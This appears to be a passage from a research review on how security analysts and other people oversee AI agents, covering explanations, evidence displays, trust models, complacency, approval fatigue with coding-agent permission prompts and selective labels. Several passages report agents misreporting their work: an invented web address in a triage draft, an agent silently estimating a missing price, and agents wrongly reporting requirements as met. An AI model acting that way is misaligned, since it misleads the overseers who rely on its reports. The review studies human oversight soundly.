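An analyst can use a screenshot to check one claim, whereas an explanation gives reasons for the whole verdict. Researchers tested how explanations affect people's decisions well before language models wrote them. Earlier systems explained a prediction by, for example, highlighting the part of an image that influenced it most. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites Bansal and colleagues (2021) as showing that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right.

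Other researchers hoped that explanations would reduce over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as an example of using explanations to help people understand a system and its reliability. However, Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, concluded that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The main alternative to explanations is to make people consider the evidence themselves.

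*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes similarly disappointing results with security tools. It cites one explanation tool that analysts in a working SOC used little and that did not make them more accurate, and research in which standard explanation techniques did not suit analysts who had many alerts and little time.

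In a larger experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with clickable sources, or with both.

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Accepted the AI's wrong answers |
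|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about five. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered it for wrong ones by 10. Most of that protection disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources. (People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.)

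Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although those who clicked may already have been more careful. Even those who clicked accepted the wrong answer more often than not. The links in the experiment were real and mostly relevant, so links from an agent that cites poor sources would probably help less. A screenshot inside a triage report saves the analyst the click, but the analyst still has to read it.

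Participants accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself. An explanation can therefore help a reader catch a wrong verdict if the error shows in the text, but a smooth explanation lacks that clue.

Palod and colleagues tested explanations on people who had no practical way to check the answer. They gave 125 participants exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments on both sides.

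People accepted 75.0% of right answers when they saw the full reasoning and 60.4% when they saw only the answer, so the reasoning seems to have helped. For wrong answers, the figures were 54.0% and 54.2%. The paper's abstract says that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but the results don't support this for wrong answers.

The results for the one-sided argument fit their warning better. It raised acceptance of right answers to 74.0% and of wrong answers to 58.0%. Participants also rated it helpful more often than any other kind of explanation. Arguments on both sides led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 46.9%, and to 67.7% acceptance of right answers. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could account for differences of four or seven points.

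These two experiments support the claim that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI. They give weaker support to the claim that explanations are as persuasive when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In triage, the effect on wrong answers matters more than the average effect, because a persuasive explanation for a wrong benign verdict can lead an analyst to end an investigation.

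### Does easier checking make people more accurate?

Evidence that people can inspect quickly saves time. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) asked 14 people to check and correct the answers of an agent that searches the web. On average, only about three of the agent's 12 steps per task contained anything relevant to its answer. HANSEL picks out the relevant pages, highlights the key passages and presents the pages live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. Readers can't change a filter in a screenshot, and an ordinary link may open the page without the agent's filters.

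On tasks they got right, participants took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the agent's full log and ordinary links. They submitted correct answers in 82% of tasks with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in their confidence was clearer, at 6.1 on a seven-point scale with HANSEL and 4.8 without it. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted its answer without checking whether those actions were correct.

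*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a test with 12 people. Its display listed a task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and stated the agent's assumptions. Participants who recognised a wrong result took 230 seconds on average with this display, compared with 271 with the agent's ordinary log. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the display and 73% without it. But when participants accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was higher with the display, at 4.8 out of seven compared with 3.6.

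The check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met received a check mark. In an earlier test of three other designs, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants in that test caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between designs.

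Both studies are too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. But they suggest that a SOC shouldn't treat faster reviews and greater confidence as proof that a new evidence display helps analysts catch more errors.

### What the agent didn't look up

An analyst can't learn from a screenshot or a well-written rationale which searches the agent should have run but didn't. This matters in triage because the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often dismissed real attacks after a search returned nothing. An analyst who confirms every item in such a report may still miss the attack.

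People are worse at noticing omissions than errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI's reasoning about a moral situation described in a picture and text. They had planted an error in some of the reasoning.

| Reasoning shown | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 16% |
| Missing step | 39% |
| Invented detail | 66% |
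| Contradiction | 69% |

Moral judgements differ from log analysis, so the percentages won't apply directly to triage. But these readers could compare the reasoning with the whole situation. An analyst can't see the contents of a log that the agent never searched, so omissions should be harder to notice.

Confident wording also made readers less likely to spot errors, although it did not change how much they agreed with the AI or said they trusted it. This is a reason to be cautious about Elastic's instruction to write summaries with "no hedging". It is also relevant to the university analysts' habit of deleting the Companion's statements of uncertainty from the final report.

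A record of an agent's steps can help reviewers notice skipped work if they know what the agent should have done. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), 20 people reviewed an agent's completed work using such a record. Some saw steps for only two sheets of a spreadsheet and realized that the agent had skipped the third. Participants who relied mainly on the finished output often checked that the expected files and entries were present, but not that they were correct.

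Analysts at the university SOC sometimes caught omissions in this way. On four tickets they told the Companion that it had skipped a step, once asking, "did you check the microsoft defender too?" On two others they asked it to search more widely, for example over a longer period. One analyst saw from a screenshot that a search had found nothing because the agent had looked in only one log. A sentence saying the search returned no results would not have revealed the mistake.

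These analysts knew the SOC's tools and could compare the agent's routine with their own. Someone without that knowledge has little basis for judging the agent's work. One participant in research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues described "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search" because there was no way to check. In the first of their three studies, when an agent couldn't find a child's ticket price for an aquarium, it usually estimated one, and only half of the people affected noticed.

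Agents can report the gaps they detect. Hahn and colleagues built a tool for a company SOC that writes up the cause of an incident. The tool must list data gaps and assumptions, and write "Not available in provided data" instead of inferring a missing detail. Such a list can show an analyst where to look next, but it won't include searches the agent failed to identify.

### How vigilant were the analysts?

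Banstola and colleagues conclude that their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust an AI too much and stop checking. Several findings support this conclusion. Analysts refused to rely on text they couldn't verify, changed about a third of the verdicts and recommendations, and caught the invented web address. They also added at least one screenshot of their own to the material the agent collected in 51 of the 108 reports.

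Analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 of them milder, and never recommended stronger action than the agent had. Many of these decisions were probably sensible, since most alerts are harmless. But closing a ticket with no action is also the quickest way to finish it, so hurried analysts could have produced much the same record as careful ones.

Analysts overturned none of the 38 benign verdicts, so the study has no example of an analyst catching a threat that the agent had cleared. People in the Microsoft trial missed such threats much more often when they saw the agent's verdict. The Companion may have been right on all 38, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so there is no way to tell from the study how many threats the agent missed or how many of the analysts' changes were correct. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that outside analysts could redo some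 of the tickets.

The one invented address is also weak evidence that analysts are vigilant. The researchers compared drafts with the raw tool results and found no other fabrication in the 108 tickets. That is encouraging about the agent, but it means analysts had only one fabrication to catch, which they did. On 91 tickets, analysts sent the agent no message after the opening request. They may have checked the evidence by reading it, but the logs don't show how closely they read.

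The choice of analysts and tickets also favoured careful use. Managers gave access to experienced staff because these analysts would be less likely to overlook the agent's mistakes. The analysts could also avoid tickets they thought the Companion would handle badly. A newer analyst required to use it on every alert might check its work less well. The researchers had also built the tool they were evaluating, although they based much of their analysis on system records.

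The SOC had not officially approved the Companion, so analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues expect that this also encouraged some caution, and they ask how trust might change if managers formally adopted the tool. By the last two weeks of the study, the analyst who had used it on the most tickets told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

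## How do trust and checking change as an agent keeps being right?

An analyst's belief in a reliable agent and their attention to the evidence can change separately, and either change may lead them to check the agent less. After many correct verdicts, they may expect the next one to be right and want stronger evidence before overruling it. They may also stop looking closely enough to see the evidence at all.

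Studies of other tasks suggest that people rely heavily on an AI from the start, rely on it less when they learn it has made mistakes, and check its output less closely as a session goes on. There is little direct evidence from security operations. Microsoft's trial lasted one session, and the university study recorded that analysts used the Companion more over time, but not how closely they read its reports.

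### A model of belief

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust as a running tally of a machine's successes and failures. In simplified form, a person's expected trust is

(a + s) / (a + b + s + wf)

Here *s* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures the person has noticed. The numbers *a* and *b* set the starting belief. A larger *a* makes the person more trusting at first, a larger *b* makes them less trusting, and if both are large, new results change the belief slowly. The weight *w* is how much one failure counts compared with one success. The formula is the average of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1.

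Suppose an analyst starts out undecided, with *a* and *b* both equal to 1, and a failure counts five times as much as a success.

| What the analyst has noticed | Calculation | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 50 successes | 51/52 | 0.98 |
| 50 successes and one failure | 51/57 | 0.89 |
| 100 successes and one failure | 101/107 | 0.94 |
| 305 successes and one failure | 306/312 | 0.98 |

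After one noticed failure, the agent needs 255 more successes to restore the analyst's trust. A failure does less damage when the agent has a longer record of success. After only 10 successes, it would cut trust from 0.92 to 0.65, but after 500 it would reduce trust by only about a hundredth.

A failure that nobody notices can raise trust. If an analyst closes an alert about a real attack on the agent's advice and hears nothing more, they may reasonably assume the verdict was right. The miss then counts as a success, and trust rises slightly, from 51/52 to 52/53. This extends the model, because Guo and Yang assume that people see each result straight away, and analysts working through a real queue often don't.

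The share of failures that people notice also affects the level at which trust settles. If an agent is right with probability *r* and the analyst notices every result, trust approaches r / (r + w(1 − r)). For an agent that is right 95% of the time, with *w* still at 5, that is 0.79, which is too low because each failure counts five times as much as a success. An analyst who notices only one failure in five ends up at the correct level, 0.95, but only because the missed failures happen to cancel out the extra weight, and an analyst who notices no failures moves towards complete trust.

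### How well the model fits

The model is based on three patterns from earlier experiments. A person's trust at any moment depends on their trust just before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it becomes stable with repeated use. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) calls these patterns continuity, negativity bias and stabilization.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automated detector, set to be 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, alerted them when it detected a threat. They rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error in predicting these ratings was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Its predictions were helped by using each person's actual ratings from the first 10 trials and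 from every tenth trial after that.

The detector's failures affected most participants' trust more than its successes did. But the model didn't describe everyone well. Some people's trust swung widely from trial to trial, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the detector did.

The weight of 5 in the example is probably too high for many tasks. In an experiment on construction robots, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot delivered materials successfully and fell to 57.0 after it failed. The failure changed trust about 1.7 times as much as the success. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) fitted weights of 4.54 for failure and 3.79 for success, a ratio of only 1.2. At that ratio, the failure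 in the example would cut trust from 0.98 to 0.96, and about 61 successes would restore it.

People also don't always trust an AI more when it is right. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. When an AI visibly caught the adviser's mistake, participants lost trust in the adviser but gained none in the AI. Each person had only one session, so the study doesn't show whether repeated corrections would build trust in the AI.

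### Does an AI have to earn trust?

The undecided analyst in the example places almost no trust in the agent until it has a track record. People who use conversational AI seem to behave differently. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which reliance began high and fell only when people received evidence of errors.

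Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth, it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers measured how many switched to its answer.

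| Experiment | Adviser | Participants learned the right answer each time | Switched if the adviser had been always right | Switched if half right | Switched if always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

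The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the participant felt unsure about. When participants got feedback, they relied more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with 420 students, randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. This time the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer when the assistant had always been right before, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

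Feedback therefore helped people distinguish good assistants from bad ones, but it also made them more vulnerable to a good assistant's first mistake. The same risk appeared in Experiment 1, where 23 of the 24 people whose assistant had always been right accepted the false answer it argued for at the end. An analyst who receives accurate feedback on a reliable agent could likewise accept its verdict when it first misses an attack.

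Experiment 3 also included a version in which the assistant gave only a one-line answer. It persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for a conversation. But feedback had a similar effect on both, so people seem to have learned whether the assistant was reliable in much the same way with or without a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a one-line answer from an assistant that had always been right, and 6% followed one from an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

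In Experiment 4, the researchers recruited adults online and gave everyone feedback. Some participants talked to an AI, and others talked to another participant who played the adviser. Over all five questions, people who talked to the AI ended up with its answer 83% of the time, while people who talked to a human adviser ended up with that person's answer 65% of the time.

This experiment also gives the best evidence on whether people come to rely on an AI more as it keeps being right. When the AI disagreed with them on the first question, 83% of people switched to its answer. After it had been right four times, 90% did, an increase that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in these systems rather than gain it.

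That conclusion is slightly too strong. Most of the first answers in the comparison were true, while half of the last ones were false and so presumably harder to argue for. When the researchers compared questions with the same mix of true and false answers, the share rose from 74% to 90%. That rise is less likely to be due to chance, but a different comparison left the result uncertain. People may therefore give an AI most of their trust at the start and add a little as it proves right.

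The Beta model can fit this with a different starting belief. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 1, trust starts at 0.83 and reaches 0.90 after four successes. With a failure weight of 5, trust falls to 0.39 after two successes and two failures, below the 55% who followed the half-right AI. A weight of about 2.4 would fit better. The comparison is loose because the share of people who switch answers measures reliance, not any one person's belief.

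The experiments without feedback fit less well with the idea that an unnoticed failure builds trust the way a success does. If it did, reliance on the always-wrong assistant should have grown from one conversation to the next, but in Experiment 2 it showed no clear trend. Without feedback, people's trust may have stayed the same, though five short conversations are a weak test of what would happen over months.

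### Noticing an error is not enough

In Experiment 2, people answered the first four questions with high confidence. When the assistant disagreed with them on these questions, they accepted the always-wrong assistant's answer 53% of the time and the always-right assistant's answer 83% of the time. Afterwards, they also estimated that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors. Yet both groups followed the assistant equally often on the last question, about which they were unsure.

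Jones and colleagues suggest that people may keep their own answer over the assistant's without being confident enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. If analysts respond the same way, overruling one of the agent's verdicts may do little to make them more careful with the next, unless someone confirms that the agent was wrong.

Even a clear loss of trust doesn't always change what people do. In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its advice on the last question. Behavior can also change when stated trust does not. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people forecasts of rain or loan repayment, adjusting the displayed percentages to account for how people usually misjudge probabilities. Participants' decisions followed the adjusted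 forecasts more closely, but their stated trust stayed the same. Asking analysts how much they trust the agent could therefore miss a change in how they use it.

The participants in the study by Jones and colleagues had more reason to defer to the assistant than a security analyst would. They earned nothing for accuracy and had no records to inspect, and the assistant was instructed to be as persuasive as possible, even when it was wrong. A triage agent that is simply mistaken may argue less skilfully. However, people who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, though those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

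### Algorithm aversion

Earlier research found that people can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast real outcomes and then choose between a person's forecasts and a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in all five studies, but participants who had seen how it performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

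In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students would do. Some saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Others saw the same comparison for their own forecasts, for both or for neither. Each person then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for 10 new students. The researchers argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

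These results conflict with those of Jones and colleagues less than they appear to. In both cases, people were fairly willing to use the machine before they had seen its results, and became less willing after seeing it fail. A forecast of a student's exact rank is almost always off by some amount, so anyone who watched the model saw it make errors, while people who used the always-right assistants saw none.

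Experiment 4 also supports the claim that people punish machines more heavily for errors than they punish humans. The half-right AI persuaded 35 percentage points fewer people than the always-right one, while the gap for human advisers was six points and could have been due to chance. But people relied on the AI much more to begin with, so even the half-right AI persuaded slightly more people than the always-right human did.

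Trust may therefore grow or shrink depending on how often people see errors. Nizri and colleagues describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2019) in which trust rose with experience when a system was at least 70% accurate and fell when it was less accurate. This cutoff won't apply to every task, but it fits what happened at Elastic, where analysts stopped reading AI summaries that were right about 60% of the time.

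In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), the same three researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output, even slightly. Analysts at the university SOC could rewrite anything in the Companion's draft, which may have helped them tolerate its mistakes.

### Attention to a reliable machine

Attention can fade without any change in what people believe. The classic evidence is a study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, in which 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

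For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures, which the researchers called complacency. Some of the constant routines had low reliability, so a predictable record may encourage complacency even when it isn't a good one.

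The effect disappeared when participants only had to monitor the system. They then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. People were evidently able to spot the failures, and missed more of them only when they also had to handle steering and fuel management. An analyst who reviews an agent's verdicts between their own investigations is in a similar position. It makes sense for them to spend less time checking verdicts that seem reliable, but they can then miss the agent's mistakes.

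Rare targets make checking harder still. In experiments where people search a series of images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, they miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one. They tend to stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

When attacks are rare, a suspicious sign is more likely to be a false alarm, so analysts are partly right to want stronger evidence. But an analyst who stops searching early may never see the sign.

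As an agent improves, its errors become rarer and therefore harder to find. The agent in the report's opening example caught 90 of the 100 attacks among 10,000 alerts, so a reviewer reading its benign verdicts would find a missed attack about once in every 980. If the agent caught 99, that would fall to about once in every 9,800. A reviewer who read 60 benign verdicts a shift would find one miss every 16 shifts with the weaker agent and one every 163 with the better one.

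People also tend to notice fewer rare events the longer they keep watch. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement and have observed it in train driving, industrial process control and computer intrusion detection. A reviewer of benign verdicts would face both problems, because targets would be very rare and the watch would be long and repetitive.

### Experienced users of coding agents

Data from coding agents show how supervision changes over hundreds of sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally required approval before doing either, but users could switch to automatic approval.

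According to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

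Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every command, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users don't simply stop paying attention. But users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show whether experienced users caught a larger or smaller share of the agent's mistakes.

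Growing trust is only one possible explanation for the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product. Users unhappy with the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

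### Do people read what they approve?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a careful user will approve 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. They may also have more reason to reject a plan, since a safe plan can still be a poor way to do the job.

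Anthropic therefore ran a direct test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

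The decline fits both complacency and the vigilance decrement, but it explains only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, before they had much time to tire or to learn that the agent was reliable. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most of the reliance was there from the beginning. The decline could also reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say how many got that far or whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

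Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. These users decide once not to check and then have no further chance to notice a problem. A SOC makes a similar choice when it lets an agent close benign alerts without review.

Anthropic presented these figures as an argument for automated review. In the same announcement, it made "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place, the default for many customers. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study, including 800 that the tester had approved, and let through six that the tester had stopped.

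The comparison may favour the classifier because testers worked in an artificial environment where a destructive command could not damage anything of their own. They had less reason to read carefully than a programmer at work. In its earlier article, Anthropic acknowledged that automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The tester study suggests that few people check that carefully, but it didn't measure how many would with their own files at risk.

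### When people know that threats are coming

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, written by the creator of a public browser game, reports much better detection among the game's players. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are malicious. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player approved about a third of the threats.

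| | Anthropic's tester study | Approval game |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| Did people know to look for threats? | No | Yes |
| Main task | Coding | Judging commands |
| Threats stopped | 13.6% | About 66% |

Research on complacency and rare targets would predict this difference. Players expected threats, met them often and had no other work to do. They also got immediate feedback, because a mistake froze the game for a couple of seconds. But the people and the commands differed as well, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

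Some players caught the threats only by blocking nearly everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. At the other extreme, 7% approved every command. Players denied 45% of requests to delete a folder of temporary build files, a routine step in programming. In real work, that much caution would slow people down and give them a reason to turn off the prompts.

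Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase the whole disk. They missed 35% of those that reached beyond the project, for example to read stored passwords. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 65% approved. It runs a script saved in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script's contents appeared in the log just above the prompt. Most players evidently relied on the familiar name and either didn't read the script or didn't understand it.

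Players' miss rate fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end of the run, however many commands they completed. The author suggests that players may have tired, but notes that they may also have rushed as time ran out. Some people probably played more than once, and the game was too short to show how the miss rate changes over a working day.

### How approving commands differs from judging alerts

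Approving commands resembles alert triage. In both, a person sees a long series of mostly harmless items that an AI has prepared, and can accept each with one click. Careful checking takes time and usually finds no problem. Anything that makes people approve a dangerous command without reading it could also make an analyst accept a wrong benign verdict.

But analysts are likely to be more careful than programmers who are asked to approve an agent's commands. Reviewing alerts is an analyst's job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a programmer's other work. Analysts are also trained to expect attackers, while a programmer gave the agent its task and has reason to think its commands serve that task. In Microsoft's trial, 54% of the analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught the phishing email it had wrongly cleared, four times the share of Anthropic's testers who stopped the dangerous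 command. However, one in five emails in Microsoft's trial was a threat, far more than most SOCs see.

Judging an alert can also be harder than judging a command. A programmer can often tell that a command is dangerous from its text, but an analyst has to work out what happened from logs that may be incomplete. A programmer who approves a command that deletes their files will also probably find out within minutes, while an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may hear nothing for months. By then, people may not connect the damage with that alert.

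## Why can trust grow beyond what the agent's accuracy justifies?

An agent can be right almost every time an analyst checks it and still miss a large share of attacks. Most alerts are harmless, so analysts mostly see the agent succeed on cases where "benign" was the likely answer. When it wrongly clears an attack, they usually don't find out.

### One queue, several scores

Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 100 are real threats. The agent has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless alerts.

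| | Judged malicious | Judged benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The agent is 97.8% accurate overall, and its benign verdicts are right 99.8% of the time. But it misses one threat in five, and a program that called everything benign would be 99% accurate.

An analyst who thinks the next benign verdict is 99.8% likely to be right has calibrated trust, but would be mistaken to conclude that the agent seldom misses an attack. Any alert in this queue had a 99% chance of being harmless before the agent looked at it, so the verdict raises that chance by less than a percentage point. Similarly, in the Microsoft trial, Bono correctly told analysts that about 95% of benign verdicts were right, although the agent missed one threat in five.

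Analysts correct this mistake slowly through experience, because only about one benign verdict in 486 is wrong. An analyst who read 60 benign verdicts a shift, and recognised wrong ones as often as analysts did in Microsoft's trial, would recognise one about every 15 shifts.

Analysts can learn far less about an agent's accuracy from a real queue. At the base rate of 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about one in 49,000 of the same agent's benign verdicts would be wrong, and the analyst would need more than three years to see a wrong one.

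The mistakes that analysts do see can also mislead them. Of the agent's 218 errors in the example, 198 are false alarms, which analysts discover as they investigate the flagged alerts. They could reasonably infer that the agent is overcautious, and so anything it clears must be safe. This would fit what happened at the university SOC, where analysts changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them milder, although nobody asked them whether they reasoned this way.

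### Closed alerts rarely reveal the right answer

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which true outcomes anyone sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal version to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), whose main example was bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past bail decisions hide the outcomes that a risk score is supposed to predict. A defendant held in jail can't miss a court date, so the records can't show whether they would have missed it if released.

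In 1983, Begg and Greenes described a closely related problem in medicine, known as verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive, they seldom find the people the first test missed. The first test then appears to detect a larger share of disease than it does.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem in probabilities. The goal is to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a case is positive given what is known about it. But the available data give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same chance among cases where a human made the decision that reveals the outcome. In triage, Y = 1 would mean a real threat, X the alert and its logs, and D = 1 that someone investigated.

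In the example queue, suppose analysts investigate all 278 flagged alerts correctly and nobody reopens the rest. The team's records then contain 80 known attacks, all of which the agent caught, so its recall appears to be 100%. If two of the 20 missed attacks later cause visible damage, apparent recall falls only to about 98% (80 of 82). The records would show the true recall of 80% only if all 20 were discovered.

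The problem is easier to fix in triage than in bail decisions, because an investigator may still be able to find out whether an alert was closed correctly while the logs exist, whereas nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. Until someone checks, the analyst is in much the same position as participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues who received no feedback and relied on a bad assistant as much as a good one.

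The 2018 paper proposes filling some of the gaps with human judgement. Where experts consistently make the same decision, the algorithm treats that decision as the answer. This is reasonable if the experts decide independently, but analysts who have all read the same AI verdict may agree because of it.

### When agreement stands in for accuracy

The easiest way to score an agent is to compare its verdicts with the analysts' final decisions. Vendors often treat this agreement rate as accuracy. CrowdStrike, a security company, reports that its triage agent agreed with its own human experts more than 98% of the time, "demonstrating its accuracy". CrowdStrike developed the agent with those experts and trained it on millions of triage decisions, so the agent could score highly partly because it had learned the experts' mistakes.

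An agreement rate gives very little information about misses when analysts accept benign verdicts. Suppose the analysts in the example correctly reject every false alarm and accept every benign verdict. The next table compares the agent with two worse ones.

| Agent | Threats missed | True accuracy | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 2% false alarms | 20 | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| 40% recall, 2% false alarms | 60 | 97.4% | 98.0% |
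| Calls everything benign | 100 | 99.0% | 100% |

Analysts disagree with the agent only when it raises a false alarm, so halving its recall leaves the agreement rate unchanged, and an agent that flags nothing gets a perfect score.

Showing people the AI's answer first can also raise the agreement rate, even if the AI doesn't change. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) showed this in an experiment with 410 online workers, who labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, and others worked without suggestions.

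| Model whose labels were scored | F1 against people who worked alone | F1 against people who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

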